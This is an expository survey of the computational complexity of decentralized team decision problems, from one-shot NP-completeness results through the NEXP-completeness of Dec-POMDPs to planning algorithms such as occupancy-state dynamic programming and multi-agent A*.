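The simplest team problem with finitely many signals and actions has no probabilities. Each pair of signals has a list of acceptable pairs of actions, and the problem is to decide whether the members have policies that always produce an acceptable pair without communicating. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (1982), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem can be solved in linear time if each of two members has two options, but is NP-complete if one has two options and the other has three.

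The two-option case is easy because it is an instance of 2-satisfiability, the satisfiability problem for formulas with two variables or negated variables in each clause. Each signal of each member has one variable, which is true if the member picks option 1 after that signal and false if the member picks option 2. Each unacceptable pair of actions becomes a clause. For example, if the members must not both pick option 1 after signals i and j, the clause is "not xᵢ or not yⱼ".

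If one part of a two-part clause is false, the other must be true. An algorithm can therefore set one variable and follow the forced consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries the opposite value, and if that also fails, no solution exists. If one of the values doesn't lead to a contradiction, the algorithm can keep all the values it has set so far for good, because every clause that contains one of those variables is now satisfied, so the search doesn't branch exponentially.

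Suppose two team members each see A or B and press button 1 or 2. They must press the same button unless both see B, in which case they must press different buttons. If the first member presses 1 after A, the second must press 1 after both signals. The first member must then also press 1 after B, to match the second member's response to A. Both therefore press 1 when both see B, which is not allowed. Starting with button 2 leads to the same contradiction, so no pair of policies always works.

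With three options, ruling one out still leaves a choice, so one decision no longer forces the next. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis give a somewhat involved proof of NP-completeness, but there is also a short one. Take a formula with three literals (variables or negated variables) in each clause. One member sees a variable and picks true or false. The other sees a clause and picks one of its literals. The pair of actions is unacceptable if that literal is false under the value the first member picked. Policies that always work exist exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The first member's policy is then a satisfying assignment, and the second member's policy picks a true literal in each clause.

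Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that adding a third member also makes the problem NP-complete, even if every member has only two options. In their proof, each member sees one variable of a formula and gives it a value. If all three see the same variable, they must give it the same value, which makes their three tables identical. If they see the three variables of a clause, their values must satisfy the clause.

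All of these problems are hard only because the team members must act on separate signals. If they pooled their signals, the problems would be trivial, since the team could look up an acceptable combination of actions for the signals it received.

Tsitsiklis and Athans also asked whether the problem gets easier when each member can infer something about the other's signal. It can be solved in polynomial time if one member always knows what the other saw, or if each signal leaves at most two possibilities for the other member's signal. But it is already NP-complete when one member has three options and can narrow the other's signal down to three possibilities, while the other has two options and can narrow the first member's signal down to two. The problem is also easy in the important case where both members measure the same quantity with a small bounded error, because their signals are then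 never far apart and dynamic programming can work through the possible values in order.

If no compatible policies exist, the members have to communicate. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied the case where each member has part of the input and together they must compute a yes-or-no function. They proved that finding the smallest number of bits the members need to exchange is also NP-complete. Tsitsiklis and Athans suggest that it may be worth letting members exchange more messages than necessary, because this can greatly reduce the computation needed to design their policies.

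### The best average result

Often no joint policy works for every pair of signals, so the team wants the one that does best on average. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that finding it is NP-hard even for two members with two options each and a cost that is always 0 or 1. In the A-and-B example, if all four pairs of signals are equally likely, the best joint policy succeeds 75% of the time. Always pressing button 1 achieves this, since it fails only when both members see B. One can solve a game this small by inspection, but the method of forced consequences doesn't help in general, because it is unclear which requirements to give up.

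The hardness follows from a similar contrast in logic. It is easy to decide whether an assignment can satisfy all the clauses of a formula with two variables per clause, but NP-complete to decide whether one can satisfy at least K of them. Such a formula can be turned into a team problem in which each member sees one variable and picks a value for it. If they see the same variable, they are penalized for picking different values, and these cases are so likely that a mismatch adds more to the expected penalty than violating every clause would. If they see different variables, the penalty is 1 when their values violate a clause on those variables. The best joint policy is then an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

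Tsitsiklis and Athans's main example was a detection problem. Two sensors each send one bit to a centre, which decides between two hypotheses. The centre accepts the second hypothesis only if both bits are 1, and the goal is to minimize the probability of error. This problem is NP-complete even when the two sensors' readings together would always show which hypothesis is true.

The problem becomes easy if the readings are independent of each other given the true hypothesis. An optimal sensor then sends a bit that depends on whether the ratio of its reading's likelihoods under the two hypotheses exceeds a threshold. With 20 possible readings, each sensor has 21 such policies, so a planner has to compare only 441 pairs. Without independence, threshold policies may not be optimal, and there are 2^40, or about a trillion, pairs of policies in all.

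Tsitsiklis and Athans attribute the difficulty to the lack of a simple test for whether a person-by-person optimum is also team-optimal. Their results imply that, unless P = NP, for any set of optimality conditions, either a very large number of policies will meet them or policies that meet them will be hard to find. This difficulty does not arise for convex teams because, by Radner's theorem, every solution of the person-by-person conditions is optimal.

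### The discrete Witsenhausen problem

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) proved in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete. In this version, the state, the noise and both actions are integers, and the input lists the probabilities of the states and noise values. The question is whether some joint policy keeps the expected cost below a given bound.

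The proof starts from a matching problem with m elements and n triples of elements. The task is to sort the triples into three groups so that no two triples in a group overlap and the first group covers every element. The team problem has 3n starting states, one for each element of each triple. Any error left at the end is penalized so heavily that the second member must always cancel the state exactly. Different starting states must therefore never lead to the same observation.

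Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis choose the noise values so that this imposes two rules on the first member. It must move the three states of one triple by the same amount, and states that stand for the same element in different triples by different amounts. At most one state per element can then stay in place, so at least 3n − m states must move. The cost bound is just high enough to move that many states by one unit each, up or down. The first member's policy therefore divides the triples into those it leaves in place, those it moves up and those it moves down, and the triples left in place cover every element.

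Hardness of a discrete problem doesn't always carry over to the continuous one. Linear programming can be solved in polynomial time, while its integer version is NP-hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis therefore also studied teams whose signals and actions can be any numbers between 0 and 1, with a cost that changes only gradually with them. For ordinary control problems of this kind, a planner can divide the range into a fine grid and get within ε of the best cost in time polynomial in 1/ε. For teams, no algorithm can do this with the same polynomial for every problem unless P = NP.

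Neither result shows that Witsenhausen's original problem is hard. The discrete proof uses specially chosen probabilities, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis say that their continuous result extends to his problem only if the random variables are allowed to be non-normal. The original problem has two parameters, k and σ, which leaves little room to encode a difficult formula.

In all these discrete problems, the yes-or-no question is in NP. A joint policy is a pair of short tables, and an algorithm can compute its expected cost by adding one term for each combination of random events. If the members act over many steps, the tables become exponentially long, and the complexity rises to NEXP.

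## Why decentralized control is NEXP-complete

Each team member's policy is a table whose length grows exponentially with the number of steps. In 2002, Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy over many steps is NEXP-complete. This holds even for two agents whose observations together always reveal the state.

### Checking a joint policy

Membership in NEXP is the easier half of the theorem. To prove that a team can reach the threshold K, one writes out a joint policy as a table for each agent, with one action per observation history. If the horizon is shorter than the number of states, these tables are at most exponentially long. An algorithm can then check them in exponential time, as NEXP requires, by going through every combination of histories, computing the probability of each state, and adding up the expected rewards.

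In the two-agent tiger problem with T = 10, each table has 1,023 entries, and the check covers 349,525 pairs of histories. A computer can check one joint policy quickly, but there are about 10^976 to try.

The depth-first walk that solves POMDPs in polynomial memory doesn't work for teams. It picks the best action after one history, erases its work and moves on. In a team, an agent has to take the same action whatever its partner has observed, so one entry in its policy table affects many branches of the walk. The algorithm would have to store that entry until it had visited all of them, and there are exponentially many entries.

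The upper bound depends on the short horizon. If the horizon is written in binary, the tables can be doubly exponentially long, and Bernstein and colleagues knew of no tight upper bound for that case.

### The tiling problem

The hardness proof starts from the problem of filling an n by n board with tiles. There are a few tile types, with an unlimited supply of each. One list gives the pairs of types that may stand side by side, and another gives the pairs that may stand one above the other. The corner square (0, 0) must hold a tile of type 0. A tiling is consistent if it obeys all these rules, and the problem is to decide whether a consistent tiling exists.

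For example, suppose there are two tile types, 0 and 1. The only permitted horizontal pair is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and vertical neighbours must be equal. A 2 by 2 board has a consistent tiling, with 0 then 1 in each row. A 4 by 4 board has none, because no tile may be placed to the right of a 1.

The puzzle is NEXP-complete if n is given in binary. A side length of 2^20 takes only 21 binary digits to write, but the board has about 1.1 trillion squares. A filled board is therefore an exponentially long proof that an algorithm can check square by square. The puzzle is hard for NEXP because a tiling can record the run of a machine. Each row holds the contents of the machine's memory at one step, and the vertical rules ensure that each row follows from the one before.

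### Asking two agents about two squares

Bernstein and colleagues published a simpler version of the hardness proof in 2000. Their process draws two squares at random, one bit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the bits of the first square and agent 2 only those of the second. Each agent then names a tile type for its square. The reward is −1 if the answers break one of the following rules, and 0 otherwise:

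- If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same.
- If the second square is directly to the right of the first, the tiles must be a permitted horizontal pair.
- If the second square is directly below the first, the tiles must be a permitted vertical pair.
- If the first square is (0, 0), agent 1 must name type 0.

The agents can get an expected reward of 0 exactly when a consistent tiling exists. If one exists, both agents can answer from it. Conversely, if the expected reward is 0, no draw leads to a broken rule. The agents' tables are then identical by the first rule, and the table they share is a consistent tiling by the other rules.

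The process cannot store the two squares in its state, because there are n⁴ pairs of squares (about 10^24 for n = 2^20) and the reduction must produce a model whose size is polynomial in the number of digits of n. The state instead records only how the squares are related. The agents can remember their squares because their policies depend on the whole observation history.

A small record is enough because of how binary addition works. Adding 1 to a number turns the 1s at its low end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1 and leaves the remaining digits alone. The process generates the lowest digits first and alternates between the two squares. If the second square is directly to the right of the first, the paired digits of their horizontal coordinates must be zero or more (1, 0) pairs, then one (0, 1) pair, then only equal pairs. Their vertical coordinates must match in every digit. The process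 can check this by recording which part of the pattern it has reached and counting the digits.

### Why a single controller could bluff

The proof fails if one decision maker sees both squares, because that decision maker can then fake a tiling that does not exist (Allen, 2015, *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*).

On the impossible 4 by 4 board, for example, a controller that sees both squares can name tile 0 for the first and tile 1 for the second when the second is directly to the right of the first, and tile 0 for both otherwise. It never breaks a rule, so its expected reward is 0. But its answers don't come from any tiling, because it gives the same square different tiles. It names tile 1 for (1, 0) when that square is second and its left-hand neighbour is first, but tile 0 when (1, 0) is first and its right-hand neighbour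 is second.

Two separated agents cannot adapt their answers in this way. An agent asked about (1, 0) does not know which square its partner has, so it needs one answer that fits all the possibilities. At best, the agents break one rule in each row, for instance by both using the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1. Four of the 256 equally likely draws then give them a reward of −1, so their expected reward is −1/64.

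A team with a perfect score must therefore have agreed on one consistent tiling before the process begins. Finding a joint policy that earns this score means solving the tiling problem for the whole board, although the team answers for only two squares in each run.

### The five phases

In the simpler process, neither agent sees how the two squares are related. The proof from 2000 therefore does not cover decentralized MDPs (Dec-MDPs), the special case in which the agents' observations jointly determine the state. Bernstein and colleagues extended the proof to Dec-MDPs with three agents by adding an agent who sees the whole state but can't influence anything, but they left the two-agent case open.

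With two agents, each part of the state must be seen by at least one agent. If an agent learned how the squares were related before choosing its tile, it could adapt its answer. The process therefore has to compute the relation after the agents have chosen. By then the state no longer contains the squares, so the agents have to repeat them. The 2002 proof does this in five phases. The table follows a run that Bernstein and colleagues give for a 4 by 4 board, where a location has four bits, two for the horizontal coordinate and two for the vertical, each pair with the lower bit first.

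| Phase | Steps | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 1 | The process picks one bit of each location to check later, and fixes its value | Agent 1's third bit will be 1, and agent 2's second bit will be 1 |
| Generate | 5 | Each agent receives its location bit by bit | Agent 1 receives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is (1, 1). Agent 2 receives 0, 1, 1, 0, which is (2, 1) |
| Query | 1 | Each agent names a tile | Agent 1 names 0 and agent 2 names 1 |
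| Echo | 4 | Each agent repeats its location bit by bit | Both repeat their bits correctly |
| Test | 1 | The process compares the tiles with the rules | The squares are horizontal neighbours, and 0 may stand to the left of 1, so the reward is 0 |

The generate phase takes one more step than the number of bits, because the process needs a step to move on to the query. In general, the horizon is 4 log n + 4, where the logarithm is to base 2. This gives 12 steps for the 4 by 4 board and 84 for a board of side 2^20. For a fixed set of tile types, the number of states grows no faster than the fifth power of log n.

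During the echo phase, the process tracks the relation between the two locations as before. In the example, the pairs of bits are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which is the pattern for horizontal neighbours.

Both agents see the current phase, the step within it, and the relation computed so far. Each agent also sees its own location bits, its own tile, and which bit of its partner's location the process will check. Neither knows which of its own bits the process will check. Together they see everything in the state.

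### Why the agents must echo honestly

Without the check, the agents could avoid every rule by claiming to have two distant squares. The hidden check bit makes this too risky, because the reward is −1 if an agent repeats the checked bit incorrectly.

Suppose an agent, say agent 1, is the first to echo a bit falsely. Agent 2 knows which of agent 1's bits the process will check, but has had no way to tell agent 1. Actions in the select and generate phases don't affect what happens next, neither agent sees the other's tile, and all earlier echoes were truthful and so depended only on the locations. To agent 1, each of its four bits is therefore equally likely to be the checked one, and the false echo earns a reward of −1 with probability 1/4. On a board of side 2^20, the probability would be 1/40. Since no reward is positive, a joint policy with an expected reward of 0 can never include a false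 echo.

As a side effect of the check, each agent learns one bit of its partner's location before choosing a tile. In the example, agent 1 learns that its partner's second bit is 1. Its own second bit is 0, so it knows that the squares differ and could use a tile for (1, 1) that it would not use otherwise.

Bernstein and colleagues deal with this by considering only the cases where the revealed bit matches the agent's own. The partner might then have the same square, so both agents must have one fixed answer for that square, whichever bit was revealed. These answers form a single tiling, which must obey the rules for neighbours because neighbouring squares always share at least one bit. For example, the squares (1, 1) and (2, 1) share both bits of their vertical coordinate. In a quarter of the draws, each agent sees one of these shared bits, and the process then tests the agents' fixed answers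 against each other.

If the agents in the five-phase process could pool their observations, they would form a single agent that sees the state. This agent would know which bits were checked. It could name any two tiles, repeat the checked bits correctly and choose the other bits so that the claimed squares were not neighbours. It would always earn 0, whether or not a consistent tiling existed. Dividing the observations between two agents thus raises the complexity of planning from P-complete to NEXP-complete.

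### What is lost without a common belief state

In the tiling process, an agent can compute a correct belief about its partner's location, but it can't choose a tile from this belief alone. Suppose agent 1 is given the square (1, 1). Its answer must fit what agent 2 would name for (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Those answers must fit what agent 1 would name for their neighbours, and so on across the board. Agent 1 lacks information about its partner's policy and can't get it by observing the process.

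A single agent with partial observation avoids this problem because it can use everything it has observed whenever it acts. It can therefore choose its action after one history without considering what it would have done after another. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) describes the difference this way: decentralized problems lack a single decision maker with perfect recall, meaning one who still has all the information on which earlier decisions were based. Standard dynamic programming needs such a decision maker.

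A planner can restore a kind of belief state by tracking the joint distribution of the state and all the agents' histories. Garrido-Merchán calls this distribution sufficient for planning, but its size grows with the number of histories. He also uses the completeness results to derive a limit on all such methods. If an efficient procedure could turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of polynomial size, all of NEXP would lie inside PSPACE, so PSPACE, EXP and NEXP would be equal.

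Another approach, the interactive POMDP, gives each agent beliefs about both the world and possible models of the other agent. Since the other agent may also have beliefs about the first, the beliefs become nested. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) reports that this model does not lower the worst-case complexity, even when the nesting stops at a finite level.

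### One prover and two provers

The same rise from PSPACE to NEXP occurs in the theory of interactive proofs, where a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover tries to convince the verifier that the answer to some problem is "yes". The verifier may flip coins and keep the results secret. It can check exactly the problems in PSPACE with one prover (IP = PSPACE), and exactly those in NEXP with two provers who can't communicate with each other (MIP = NEXP). *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1991) proved the two-prover result.

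The verifier corresponds to the decision process and the provers to the agents. The questions are observations, the answers are actions, and the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts. A prover's strategy maps the questions it has received to its answers, just as a policy maps observation histories to actions. The upper bound for two provers has the same proof as the one for teams, which is to guess both strategies and check them against all the verifier's coin flips.

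A second prover helps because the verifier can use it to test whether the first is answering from a fixed table. A lone prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions, like the controller who saw both squares. The verifier therefore asks the first prover all its questions and the second prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know which other questions the verifier asked, so if the first prover's answers depend on those questions, the two will sometimes disagree. If there are q questions, each round gives the verifier at least a 1/q chance of catching provers who would otherwise deceive it, and it can repeat the test until the chance of missing them is tiny.

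Provers who pass this test must answer as if from one table fixed in advance. The table can be exponentially long, but the verifier reads only a few entries. The tiling process enforces the same consistency by requiring both agents to answer with the same tile when they are given the same square.

The two classes also differ in this way when described as games. The quantified-formula game behind the PSPACE-hardness of POMDPs has one existential player and one opponent. Babai and colleagues cite Peterson and Reif's earlier characterization of NEXP by a game with two existential players, who cannot communicate with each other, though the opponent communicates with both. Replacing the opponent with random coin flips does not lower the complexity of either game.

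### Approximate solutions are hard too

The tiling proof concerns exact optimality. If no consistent tiling exists, at least one of the n⁴ pairs of squares in the simpler process must lead to a broken rule, so the expected loss is at least 1/n⁴, or about 10^−24 for n = 2^20. The proof therefore leaves open whether a policy very close to the best is easy to find.

The reduction rules out some kinds of approximation. No efficient algorithm can find a joint policy whose loss is within a factor of 10 of the smallest possible, because the smallest loss is 0 whenever a consistent tiling exists, so the algorithm would have to find a perfect policy. Scaling up the rewards also rules out absolute guarantees such as "within 0.1 of the best reward", as it does for POMDPs. Multiplying the rewards by n⁴ raises the bound on the loss to 1, and this factor takes only about 80 binary digits to write when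 n = 2^20.

The remaining case is an error that is small compared with the full range of rewards. Two-prover proofs have a much larger gap between "yes" and "no" cases. On an input of length N, the provers can convince the verifier with probability above 1 − 2^(−N) if the correct answer is "yes". If it is "no", no pair of strategies succeeds with probability above 2^(−N). An algorithm that estimated the provers' best chance of success to within 1/4 could therefore solve every problem in NEXP.

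This carries over directly to Dec-POMDPs with a compact description, where each bit of the verifier's memory becomes one yes-or-no feature of the hidden state. The translation is harder with full probability tables, because a verifier with polynomial memory can be in exponentially many states. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich et al., 2003) modelled teams of agents as multi-prover protocols and proved that some complexity bounds hold even for approximation. Later work on Dec-POMDPs, including the 2026 paper on risk-seeking policy iteration, cites this result as showing that the NEXP-hardness extends to approximate solutions.

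### What the lower bound assumes

The lower bound for teams needs no unproved assumption, unlike the one for a single agent with partial observation. Babai and colleagues draw the same contrast for interactive proofs. A verifier with two provers can efficiently check answers to problems that provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, but with one prover this is known only under the assumption that P and PSPACE differ.

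The unconditional result covers only deterministic algorithms. Babai and colleagues say they could not extend it to randomized ones because nobody had ruled out that randomized polynomial-time algorithms, which may err with small probability, can solve every problem in NEXP, though hardly anyone expects this.

A stronger lower bound on the running time needs an assumption. If EXP and NEXP differ, planning for a team takes more than exponential time in the worst case. Seuken and Zilberstein conclude that it takes doubly exponential time, as trying every joint policy does, but this does not follow, because there are running times between exponential and doubly exponential.

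The theorem is also a worst-case result over all Dec-POMDPs, and some restrictions on how agents interact lower the complexity. Making the rewards independent is not enough on its own. *Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) adapts the tiling process so that the total reward separates into one part per agent, each depending only on that agent's situation and action. The problem remains NEXP-complete because each agent's actions can still affect what happens to the other.

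### Competing teams

Planning becomes even harder if a second team works against the first. In 2008, Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied games between two teams with at least two members each. They asked whether the first team has a joint policy that gives every member a positive expected reward, whatever the second team does. According to Allen, they proved that this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP machine can solve with an oracle that answers NP questions in one step.

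The machine needs the oracle to check its guess. For a single team, an algorithm can verify a joint policy by computing its expected reward. Here it must also establish that none of the second team's doubly exponentially many joint policies defeats the guess. The oracle can decide this in one step, because a successful counter-policy would prove that the guess fails. The counter-policy is exponentially long, but so is the description of the guessed policy that the machine passes to the oracle.

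Goldsmith and Mundhenk's hardness proof uses a harder version of the puzzle, in which the question is whether some consistent tiling has a bottom row that is not the top row of any consistent tiling. The first team has to know a consistent tiling. The second team can deny it a positive reward by presenting another consistent tiling whose top row matches the first team's bottom row. As before, each team needs two members because a lone member would learn all the squares in question and could bluff. The proof therefore left open the complexity of games in which one or both teams have a single member.

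In these games, the second team may harm itself to harm the first. Allen considered a milder form of competition, in which the first team needs a positive expected reward only when the second team also has one. He proved that this version is also NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size.

### Unlimited time

With an infinite horizon, planning is undecidable even for teams that jointly observe the state, as Bernstein and colleagues show by a reduction from POMDPs. They take any POMDP and add a second agent who sees the state but whose actions have no effect. The two agents' observations together now determine the state, but the first agent faces the same problem as before, so the undecidability of infinite-horizon POMDPs carries over to the team.

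## Structure and algorithms that make team planning feasible

In the worst case, an agent needs a separate action for every observation history, because any part of its history may help it infer what its partner has seen. If one agent's history carries no information about the other's, a much shorter policy is enough and planning is only NP-complete. For teams without this structure, planners can limit what the agents remember, or choose one agent's rule at a time. These methods find good policies for some two-agent problems over 100 steps.

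### Agents that affect each other only through the reward

In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004), Goldman and Zilberstein use the example of two robots that must meet on a grid. Each robot sees its own position but not the other's, and its moves sometimes fail. The problem has three properties:

- Independent transitions: a robot's next position depends only on its own position and move.
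- Independent observations: what a robot observes depends only on its own position and move.
- Joint full observability: the two observations together determine the state.

Goldman and Zilberstein prove that an agent in such a team always knows its own part of the state and can act optimally using only that local state and the step number.

To see why, suppose robot 2's policy is fixed. Both robots start from known cells, so robot 1 can work out in advance how likely robot 2 is to be in each cell at each step. Nothing that happens to robot 1 changes these probabilities. Two histories that bring robot 1 to the same cell at the same time therefore have the same best continuation. (If the starting cells were random and correlated, each robot would also have to remember where it started.)

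On a 10 by 10 grid with 20 steps, a policy needs at most 2,000 entries, whereas a map from all observation histories could need about 10^38. The policy tables are therefore short enough to serve as a proof that the threshold is attainable. To check them, an algorithm computes each robot's distribution over cells step by step, multiplies the two distributions, and adds up the expected rewards. This puts the problem in NP. It is also NP-hard, because it includes one-shot team problems in which the members' signals are independent and the reward alone determines which pairs of actions are acceptable.

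The next table lists what happens when these assumptions change. It combines Goldman and Zilberstein's results with those of Allen and Zilberstein.

| Team problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| General, even if the only aim is to reach a goal state cheaply | NEXP-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations, state jointly observed, shared reward | NP-complete |
| The same, with a single goal state and equal action costs | P-complete |
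| The same, with a separate reward for each agent | P-complete |
| Separate rewards, but one agent's actions can change the effects of the other's | NEXP-complete |
| Separate rewards, but one agent's actions can change which actions the other has | NEXP-complete |

For a single goal, Goldman and Zilberstein have each agent take the route with the fewest expected steps. This assumes that the quickest route is also the most reliable. Suppose one route always takes five steps, while a shortcut takes one step but leads to a dead end 10% of the time. With ten steps available, the shortcut has the lower expected cost, 1.9 instead of 5, but the longer route is better if the reward for meeting is 1,000. In general, the right balance between speed and reliability also depends on how likely the partner is to arrive.

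Allen and Zilberstein illustrate the last row with two people who interact only through a shared rowboat. If one rows across the stream, the other no longer can. Such problems are often easy, but in the worst case they are as hard as any team problem. In the hardness proof, each agent's actions leave a record in the other's part of the state, and these records are enough to rebuild the tiling process.

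Planning is NEXP-complete if one agent's actions affect the other's through a number of events proportional to the number of states, but it is in NP if the number of events grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independent transitions and observations make planning easier when the agents can't determine their own local states. That case is PSPACE-hard, since one agent may face an arbitrary POMDP while the other does nothing.

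### Sharing observations

If the agents can send each other every observation instantly and without reducing their reward, they all have the same history, and each can compute the next action for the whole team. The team is then equivalent to a single POMDP agent whose actions and observations combine those of its members. For two agents, planning becomes PSPACE-complete, or P-complete if the pooled observations determine the state.

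In the two-agent tiger problem, pooling observations gives the team two sounds per step. When the sounds agree, which happens 74.5% of the time, the agents are 97% sure where the tiger is after one step of listening instead of two. Pooling also lets each agent know exactly what the other believes.

Goldman and Zilberstein found that letting agents send messages, each of which reduces the team's reward, left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied. The planner must also decide when a message is worth the penalty, and if the penalty is large enough, the team never sends one and faces the original problem. For the two robots, the problem stays NP-complete. After they exchange positions, each robot needs to remember only those positions, the time of the exchange, the current time and its own cell, so the policy is still a short table.

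Team planning also becomes easier when agents share their observations after a delay. If each observation reaches the other agents d steps late, everything older is common knowledge and only each agent's last d observations are private. For each shared history, the team can agree on a table for each agent that lists one action for each combination of its private observations. These tables are short when d is fixed, so the depth-first walk that solves POMDPs also works here, with shared histories in place of observation histories and sets of tables in place of actions. Planning is therefore PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of agents and any fixed delay.

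The length of the delay still matters a great deal in practice. In the tiger problem, a one-step delay gives each agent nine possible tables, so the planner compares 81 pairs at each shared history. A three-step delay gives each agent 6,561 tables, or about 43 million pairs. When the delay reaches the horizon, the agents share nothing in time to use it, and the problem becomes the general decentralized one.

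### Planning from the designer's position

Without shared observations, dynamic programming doesn't work from any single agent's point of view, but it does work for a designer who chooses all the policies before the process starts. The designer sees none of the observations but remembers every rule chosen so far, and so has perfect recall even if the agents do not. The lecture notes *Designer's Approach* explain the idea and trace it to Witsenhausen.

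At each stage the designer chooses a decision rule δ, which gives each agent an action for each history it might have. The designer keeps track of the probability q(s, h) that the process is in state s and the agents have the joint history h. This distribution is the occupancy state. After rule δ, the probability of state s′ and of history h followed by the joint observation o is

q′(s′, ho) = Σₛ P(s, δ(h), s′) · O(δ(h), s′, o) · q(s, h).

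The expected reward of the stage is R(q, δ) = Σ q(s, h) · r(s, δ(h)), where the sum runs over all states and histories and r is the expected immediate reward. With t stages left, the best total is

V_t(q) = max_δ [R(q, δ) + V_(t−1)(q′)].

The formula does not average over observations because the designer receives no observations. The current occupancy state and the rule fully determine the next occupancy state.

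After both agents listen once in the two-agent tiger problem, the occupancy state has eight entries, one for each combination of tiger position and pair of sounds. The four entries with the tiger on the left are 0.361 for both agents hearing "left", 0.064 for each of the two mixed pairs, and 0.011 for both hearing "right". The other four entries mirror these. Garrido-Merchán writes out a similar eight-entry state for a problem with two rescuers.

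The designer can now evaluate any rule for the second step. In the standard version, the team earns 20 if both agents open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. If each agent opens the door opposite the sound it heard, the expected reward is about −12.2, mainly because the agents hear different sounds 25.5% of the time. If both agents listen again, the reward is −2, so that rule is better.

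### Conditioning on shared information

Agents often share some information but not all of it. Goldman and Zilberstein mention two robots that can both see the weather. The robots could agree in advance to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it doesn't.

The common-information approach handles such cases by introducing an imaginary coordinator who sees only the information that all the agents share. After each shared observation, the coordinator announces a prescription, which tells each agent what to do for each piece of private information it might have. The agents do not need to hear the announcement, because each sees the shared information and can compute the prescription itself.

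The coordinator plans with an occupancy state conditioned on the shared history. If the agents share everything, a prescription is a joint action and the problem is a POMDP. If they share nothing, the coordinator is the designer who plans in advance. The delay tables above are also prescriptions.

Garrido-Merchán describes the same construction for games between two opponents with public actions. In these games the prescriptions can be random, and the coordinator's problem becomes a game with perfect information. The method therefore depends on how information is distributed, not on whether the players share a reward.

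### Where the exponential cost returns

The occupancy state makes dynamic programming possible, but planning this way still takes a lot of computation. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the very large set of decisions the central planner has to choose from.

One drawback is the size of the occupancy state, which has 2 · 4⁹ = 524,288 entries if both agents in the tiger problem listen nine times. Planners can often shrink it by merging histories of one agent that imply the same probabilities for the state and for the other agents' histories. In this example, only the number of "left" sounds matters, so each agent has ten distinct histories instead of 512, and the occupancy state needs only 200 entries.

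The number of decision rules grows even faster. After three observations without merging, each agent in the tiger problem has eight possible histories and therefore 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. After four, each agent has about 43 million rules, which gives about 2 × 10^15 pairs of rules for the two agents.

Choosing the best pair is hard even when the later values are given. Kumar and Zilberstein proved in *Point-Based Backup for Decentralized POMDPs* (2010) that a single backup for a team is NP-complete. With two agents, one agent's best follow-up plan after an observation depends on the plans the other might be following, so each backup contains a one-shot team problem. Their exact algorithm still ran up to 100 times faster than the previous best on standard problems and could handle more than three times as many belief points.

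### Multi-agent A* with limited memory

Multi-agent A* searches through partial joint policies, which specify actions for early histories but not yet for later ones. For each partial policy, it estimates the most reward that any completion could earn, and it always extends the policy with the highest estimate. If the estimates are never too low, the first complete policy to have the highest estimate is optimal.

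Choosing a whole decision rule at once would create too many branches. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, each partial policy would have about 43 million extensions. The small-step version fixes one action for one history of one agent at a time, so the fourth step becomes 16 successive choices among three actions. The number of complete policies is the same, but the search can abandon a poor one after a few choices.

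Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*, gave up the guarantee of optimality to reach longer horizons. Their policy search makes three changes:

- Each agent remembers only its last k observations, with k at most 3 in the tests. The algorithm merges windows that lead to the same beliefs about the state and the other agents' memories, provided they still do so as older observations drop out. This merging never lowers the best reward available with the given window.
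- The algorithm limits how many partial policies it extends. It discards those that have made little progress, so it always finishes with a complete policy.
- To estimate future rewards, it solves only the next few steps as a team problem. For the remaining steps, it assumes either that the agents see the state or that they always receive the maximum reward.

A second algorithm computes upper bounds on the best reward by pretending that the agents learn the true state every few steps.

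The method worked best on Box Pushing, in which two robots earn the highest reward by pushing a large box together. For 100 steps, it found a policy with an expected reward of 2,433.5 and proved an upper bound of 2,453.4, so the policy is within 1% of optimal. Three searches that took nine seconds in total found a policy with an expected reward of 2,431.4. An earlier exact version of multi-agent A* could compute upper bounds for this problem only up to ten steps.

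It did less well on a grid problem where the best long-run policies start with moves that look bad in the short run. On the tiger problem, some of the best known policies need a window of four observations, and the search could not find them among the much larger number of candidates.

### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) also splits the joint decision, but into whole rules, one per agent. The planner selects the first agent's rule for a stage, updates the occupancy state to include it, and then selects the second agent's rule. The agents still act at the same time. Planning in sequence is still optimal because maximizing over pairs of rules is the same as maximizing over the first rule and then over the second.

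Given a linear estimate of the later value, the planner can choose one agent's action separately for each of its histories, as in a best response. This takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, while a joint backup can take doubly exponential time. But a problem with n agents then has n times as many planning steps.

This does not contradict the NP-completeness of a joint backup. To judge the first agent's rule correctly, the planner needs to know how well the second agent can respond to it, and describing those responses exactly may require a very large number of linear functions. Peralez and colleagues' algorithm keeps only one such function per step and sometimes accepts a worse policy to escape a local optimum. With unlimited running time, it comes as close to the optimum as desired, but it gives no error bound when it stops early.

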